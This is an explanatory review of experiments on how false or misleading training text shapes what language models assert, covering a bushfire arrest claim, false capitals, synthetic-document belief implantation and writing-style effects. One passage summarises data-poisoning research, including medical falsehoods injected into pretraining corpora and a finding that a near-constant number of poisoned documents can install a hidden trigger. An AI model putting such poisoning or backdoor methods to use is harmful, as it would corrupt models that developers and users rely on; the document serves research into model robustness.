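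Two features of the design limit what it can show about the frequency hypotheses. The total number of passages was fixed, so a higher share of false passages also meant more false passages and fewer true ones. The true passages gave the right answer as an alternative, without mentioning or debunking the false one.

### False posts about the Australian bushfires

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a claim that had spread on Facebook during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, that police in New South Wales had made more than 180 arrests for arson. The police had actually reported taking legal action against 183 people and charging 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

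The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens of text. In one version, 100 passages from the false posts made up less than 2% of the text. Another version contained corrected posts in the same positions, and a third contained neutral text. They ran each version three times with different random seeds, then gave each trained model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

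| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in response to prompts that did not mention arson. The models trained on false posts asserted the arrests in seven of their nine public briefings, while the other models never did so in a briefing.

The size of the effect is uncertain because it varied so much between runs. The three models trained on false posts gave 12 answers each and made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of them. No other model made it more than once, so the false posts almost certainly had some effect.

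The corrected posts led to three assertions and the neutral text to one, a difference that chance would often produce (*p* is about 0.6, even if we treat all the answers as independent). This is little evidence that every mention of a misconception makes endorsement more likely, but with only 36 answers, the experiment could easily miss a small harmful effect. The corrected posts also replaced the false ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether corrections protect a model trained on both.

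Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number of people police had arrested as 183. Others gave it as 133, 18 or 13. To find out which part of the posts the model learned the story from, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately.

| Number in the passages | Wording | Responses that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 |
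| 183 | charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | arrests for arson | 7 of 12 |
| 183 | arrests for arson | 8 of 12 |

Models learned the arrest claim from the wording, and the number made little difference. They also learned the number without the arrest claim. After training on passages that combined 183 with the wording about charges, five of the 12 responses gave 183 and none mentioned arrests. Models trained on the arrest wording never gave the accurate account, that the 24 people were charged over deliberately lit fires, while models trained on the wording about charges did so in at least half of their responses.

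A corpus search for "183" would miss a passage saying that police arrested 24 people for arson, and a labeller who checked only the number might count that passage as accurate. The stance label should depend on the misleading relationship, in this case between the people and the crime.

### Direct answers and later decisions

Someone might rely on a model's false answer to make a decision, so Tian and Rizoiu also asked for the number of people charged and compared each reply with cut-offs of 50 and 100, both above the true number of 24. As training continued, the models trained on false posts nearly stopped giving 183 as the answer, from 22 of 48 replies to 3. But they replaced it with other numbers that were also too high, so the replies fell on the wrong side of a cut-off in 86 of 96 comparisons, up from 78.

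At the end of training, the corresponding figures were 68 of 96 after neutral text and 48 of 96 after corrected posts. The corrections therefore seem to have helped, though no model gave the number 24 by then. Judging by the neutral result, most of the errors after the false posts would probably have occurred anyway.

In a second, more controlled experiment, the researchers trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country, and trained matching copies on true ones. In direct tests, which used prompts such as "The capital of France is", the models trained on false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8–100% of the time.

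The researchers then had the models use the same facts in a game. A board showed eight cities, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four. A fixed program then picked the city that best fit the answers. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often when the model had been trained on false text than when it had been trained on true text.

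The direct prompts closely resembled the training statements, while the game required the model to use the fact in an unfamiliar kind of question. A model can therefore learn to complete a false sentence without consistently relying on it elsewhere. False training still lowered accuracy in the game by 3.3 to 26.4 points, more than the false choices alone indicate, partly because mixing answers based on Paris with answers based on Berlin could lead the program to a third city.

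False statements could also weaken a model's preference for the true answer without making its direct answer wrong. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but the true capital's average advantage in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token. These apparently unaffected cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. This is another reason to record the log-probability difference instead of just whether the model answered correctly.

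### Correcting a model after false training

A model may keep repeating a falsehood after developers remove it from later training text. After training a Qwen model on false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu continued training it on text that omitted the countries involved. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

After training on true statements, models that had learned false capitals preferred the true ones in 96.4–100% of comparisons on the direct test. But their accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from choosing cities at random. Models that received the same training without earlier training on false statements reached 88.4% in the game.

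The corrected models ended only 25 of their 825 boards with the false capital, and their yes-or-no answers had become almost unrelated to the truth. These results are better evidence that the models had become less able to use facts about capitals than that they had a hidden belief in the false ones.

The damage was much smaller when the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, those models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons and reached 82.7% accuracy in the game. Real corpora are closer to this case, because most contain accurate text about bats or vaccines alongside the myths. However, the correction tests used few models and runs, and repeating "The capital of France is Paris" differs from explaining why a popular belief is wrong.

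### Claims that contradict what a model knows

The false text in the bushfire and capital experiments had to overcome only one or two facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested claims that conflicted with the model's knowledge to different degrees. For each of 24 claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 model-written documents that treated the claim as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to a rival league in 2022) to implausible (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

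Most of the claims affected related tasks as well as direct answers. For example, after training a model on documents that gave the baking temperature for cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven. The models also tended to keep the more plausible claims when a prompt warned them that they had just been trained on something false.

Models were less consistent in endorsing claims that contradicted basic science. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that contained it. Every claim had the same number of supporting documents, so the number alone cannot explain why models endorsed some claims more consistently than others.

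In *Layer of Truth*, false text displaced concrete, well-known facts more than specialized ones. One possible reason is that the claim that ice hockey is played with a ball contradicts little else the model has learned, while a false law of gravity would conflict with what it has learned about the orbits of the planets. Many popular misconceptions are more like the hockey claim, since a person can believe that bats are blind without revising much else.

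According to an appendix to *Believe It or Not*, training a model on documents clearly marked as false can still raise its belief in the claims they contain. This supports the hypothesis that every mention counts, and suggests that a warning label may not make false text safe to train on. This effect may not hold for ordinary fact-checks, which usually give the correct information and explain the error.

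### Share and absolute number

A small fraction of a corpus can be a large fraction of its text on one subject. The 46,000 documents in Dolma that endorse the claim about vaccines and autism are 31% of the documents that take a side on it. If they average 1,000 tokens each, they make up about 0.0015% of Dolma's three trillion tokens. In *Layer of Truth*, the false text's share of the corpus was the same as its share of the text on the subject, because the corpus had no other subjects.

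Alber and colleagues added medical falsehoods to a full pretraining corpus in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025). Tian and Rizoiu note that the study included models trained without the added falsehoods for comparison, and that clinical reviewers assessed the harm in generated passages without knowing which model had written them. Harm in a whole passage is a broader measure than endorsement of one claim. To apply the results to a particular myth, we would also need to know how much accurate text the corpus contained on the same subject, which we cannot work out from the false share of all tokens.

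When the goal is to make a model respond to a hidden trigger, the absolute number of poisoned documents appears to matter more than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about the same number of documents could do this in models of different sizes, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

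A hidden trigger is a phrase that makes a model behave differently whenever it appears in a prompt. Ordinary text does not contain the phrase, so the model learns no other response to it from that text. Contested claims are different, because a larger corpus usually contains more text that contradicts them.

Let *F* be the number of passages that teach the unwanted response and *C* the number that teach a competing response in the same context. The share that matters to the model might then be

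*F* / (*F* + *C*).

No passages refute a trigger (*C* is zero), so the share is 100% however large the corpus is. For a myth with 100 endorsing passages and 300 refutations, the endorsing share is 25%. If the corpus and the refutations grow tenfold but the number of endorsing passages stays at 100, the share falls to about 3%. The result for triggers is therefore compatible with the hypothesis about balance, if we measure balance among passages on the same subject. It doesn't show that a fixed number of posts could make any model endorse a myth.

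An experiment could separate share from number by holding the amount of unrelated text constant and varying the two kinds of mention independently.

| Version | Endorsing passages | Debunking passages | Support share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| C | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

If balance alone matters, models trained on A and B should endorse the myth equally often, and models trained on C should endorse it less. If only endorsing passages matter, models trained on A and C should endorse it equally often. If every mention counts, models trained on C should endorse it more often than models trained on A. Neither Churina and colleagues nor Tian and Rizoiu varied endorsing and debunking text in this way. Such an experiment would need much less compute than a full pretraining run, and it would provide direct evidence about debunking, which a correlation across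 twelve claims cannot.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

False statements that are equally frequent overall can have different effects depending on whether they agree with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* tests this with 5,000 mathematical problems. One corpus contained one random error for every right answer and produced the result mentioned earlier, in which a model with 86 million parameters gave right answers 59% of the combined probability. In another corpus, the wrong answers for each type of problem all followed a single false rule.

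With the consistent rule, a model of the same size gave the right answer only 48.8% of the time. The shortfall from 50% occurred mainly because the false answers were slightly shorter, and the figure was 49.3% when the answers had equal length. The model slightly favoured truth over scattered errors, but not over a consistent falsehood.

Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters followed the same pattern. They gave right answers 54.5–56.8% of the time when the errors in the training text were random, and 49.3–50.7% when the errors followed a consistent rule. A test on Wikipedia text also found no preference for the truth when the same substitutions were made throughout, with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

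These percentages add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers, which makes the advantage for the truth look smaller than it does in most tests. If half of the training text gives the right answer and the other half is split evenly among five errors, a model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each error 10%. It will always choose the right answer over any one error, even though it gives truth and falsehood the same total probability.

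This effect matters to users because software often selects the most likely continuation. When the 86-million-parameter models answered new problems this way, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained with errors that followed a consistent rule got 35.5%. Both groups had seen equal numbers of true and false examples in training.

The difference is clearer when falsehoods outnumber the truth. With four random errors for every right answer, the model still assigned the right answer a probability of 36.1%, whereas copying the training frequencies would give 20%. The remaining probability was spread over every error the problem could have produced, so the four errors in the training text averaged at most about 16% each. In a related experiment where the false answers followed a consistent rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the examples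 were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

Popular misconceptions resemble the consistent rule. People who believe the myth about bats all say that bats are blind, whereas people who misremember a poet's birthday give many different dates. If 40% of the text about each topic is wrong, "blind" appears in all of that 40%, while each wrong birthday may appear in only a few percent. At the same overall error rate, a myth is therefore much more likely than a scattered mistake to become the model's most probable answer, and removing random errors from the corpus would do little to prevent this.

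Some myths vary predictably. For example, rumours might blame each new vaccine for whichever disease is in the news. In one of the mathematical tests, the false answer similarly depended on a single digit visible in the problem. The right answer's share fell to 43–45% in the models with 418 million parameters or more. It is unclear whether the models had learned to favour the false system or had only become less sure of the right answers. In a 474-million-parameter model, the right answer was still more probable than the particular error the rule would produce.

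Even in arithmetic, a simplified case, one consistent rule was an exception. When the rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 55.6% of the probability to right answers. The paper reports no measurements that explain this. It also withdraws an earlier version's claim that models' preference for the truth depends on how much information it takes to describe the false system, because better measurements did not support that claim.

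Unlike these false rules, a myth also has to fit with the rest of a corpus. Text about fruit bats finding food by sight contradicts the claim that bats are blind, even if it never mentions the myth. The fragile claim about gravity shows that such background knowledge can weaken a falsehood. Counts of endorsing and debunking mentions omit this indirect evidence.

### News style and social media style

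The source of a myth may matter as well as how often it is repeated. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained LLaMA2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birth dates and universities. Each set appeared in five passages, and the two sets were written in different styles. The researchers then tested which version of each fact the model gave the higher probability.

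| Styles compared | Tests in which the model preferred the first |
|---|---|
| News and novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports and novels | 61.8% |
| News and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific reports and social media | 59.1% |
| News and scientific reports | 50.3% |

The preference for news over social media was much stronger for birth dates (77.6%) than for employers (52.5%). It also varied between models, from 57.2% for a DeepSeek model to 77.3% for Pythia-6.9B, and grew with size among the Pythia models. LLaMA2 still preferred facts from news passages to those from novels when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the preference did not simply reflect a match between the training text and the test.

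Li and colleagues suspected that models had learned in pretraining which styles tend to agree with other text. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, most of the other biographies agreed with the first group. For the rest, each group's version appeared once, without other support. When supporting biographies favored the first group nine to one, the model learned to prefer the first group's version for the remaining people too. With equal support, it had almost no preference.

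Training could also change the preference for real styles. LLaMA2 stopped favouring news over novels after training in which other text supported both equally often. When other text supported the novels nine times as often as the news, the model favoured the novels. This suggests that it used style as a clue to whether a passage would agree with the rest of the corpus, rather than following a fixed rule that newspapers are reliable.

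If this also happens in pretraining, it should often help protect models from myths. Casual posts repeating a myth would have less influence than the same number of newspaper articles refuting it. A simple support share doesn't account for this difference because it weights posts and articles equally. With 60 endorsing posts and 40 debunking articles, the share is 60%. If each article had as much influence as 1.5 posts, the weighted share would be 50%.

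That weight is invented, and we can't estimate a real one from the biographies because each style had the same number of passages. We therefore don't know how many posts it would take to outweigh an article. Even with equal numbers, the social media version won about 39% of the comparisons with news. The people were also fictional, so the model had no earlier knowledge to draw on, and Li and colleagues did not test the explanation during pretraining itself.

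Text can also agree with other text and still be false. A model could learn to give more weight to a style because text in that style is usually right about everyday facts, then do the same on a subject where many people who write that way are wrong. This may matter for claims such as the one that magnets treat arthritis, which commercial health sites present in tidy, confident prose. If models give more weight to formal writing, a well-edited sales page could do more to spread a myth than a misspelled forum post making the same claim.
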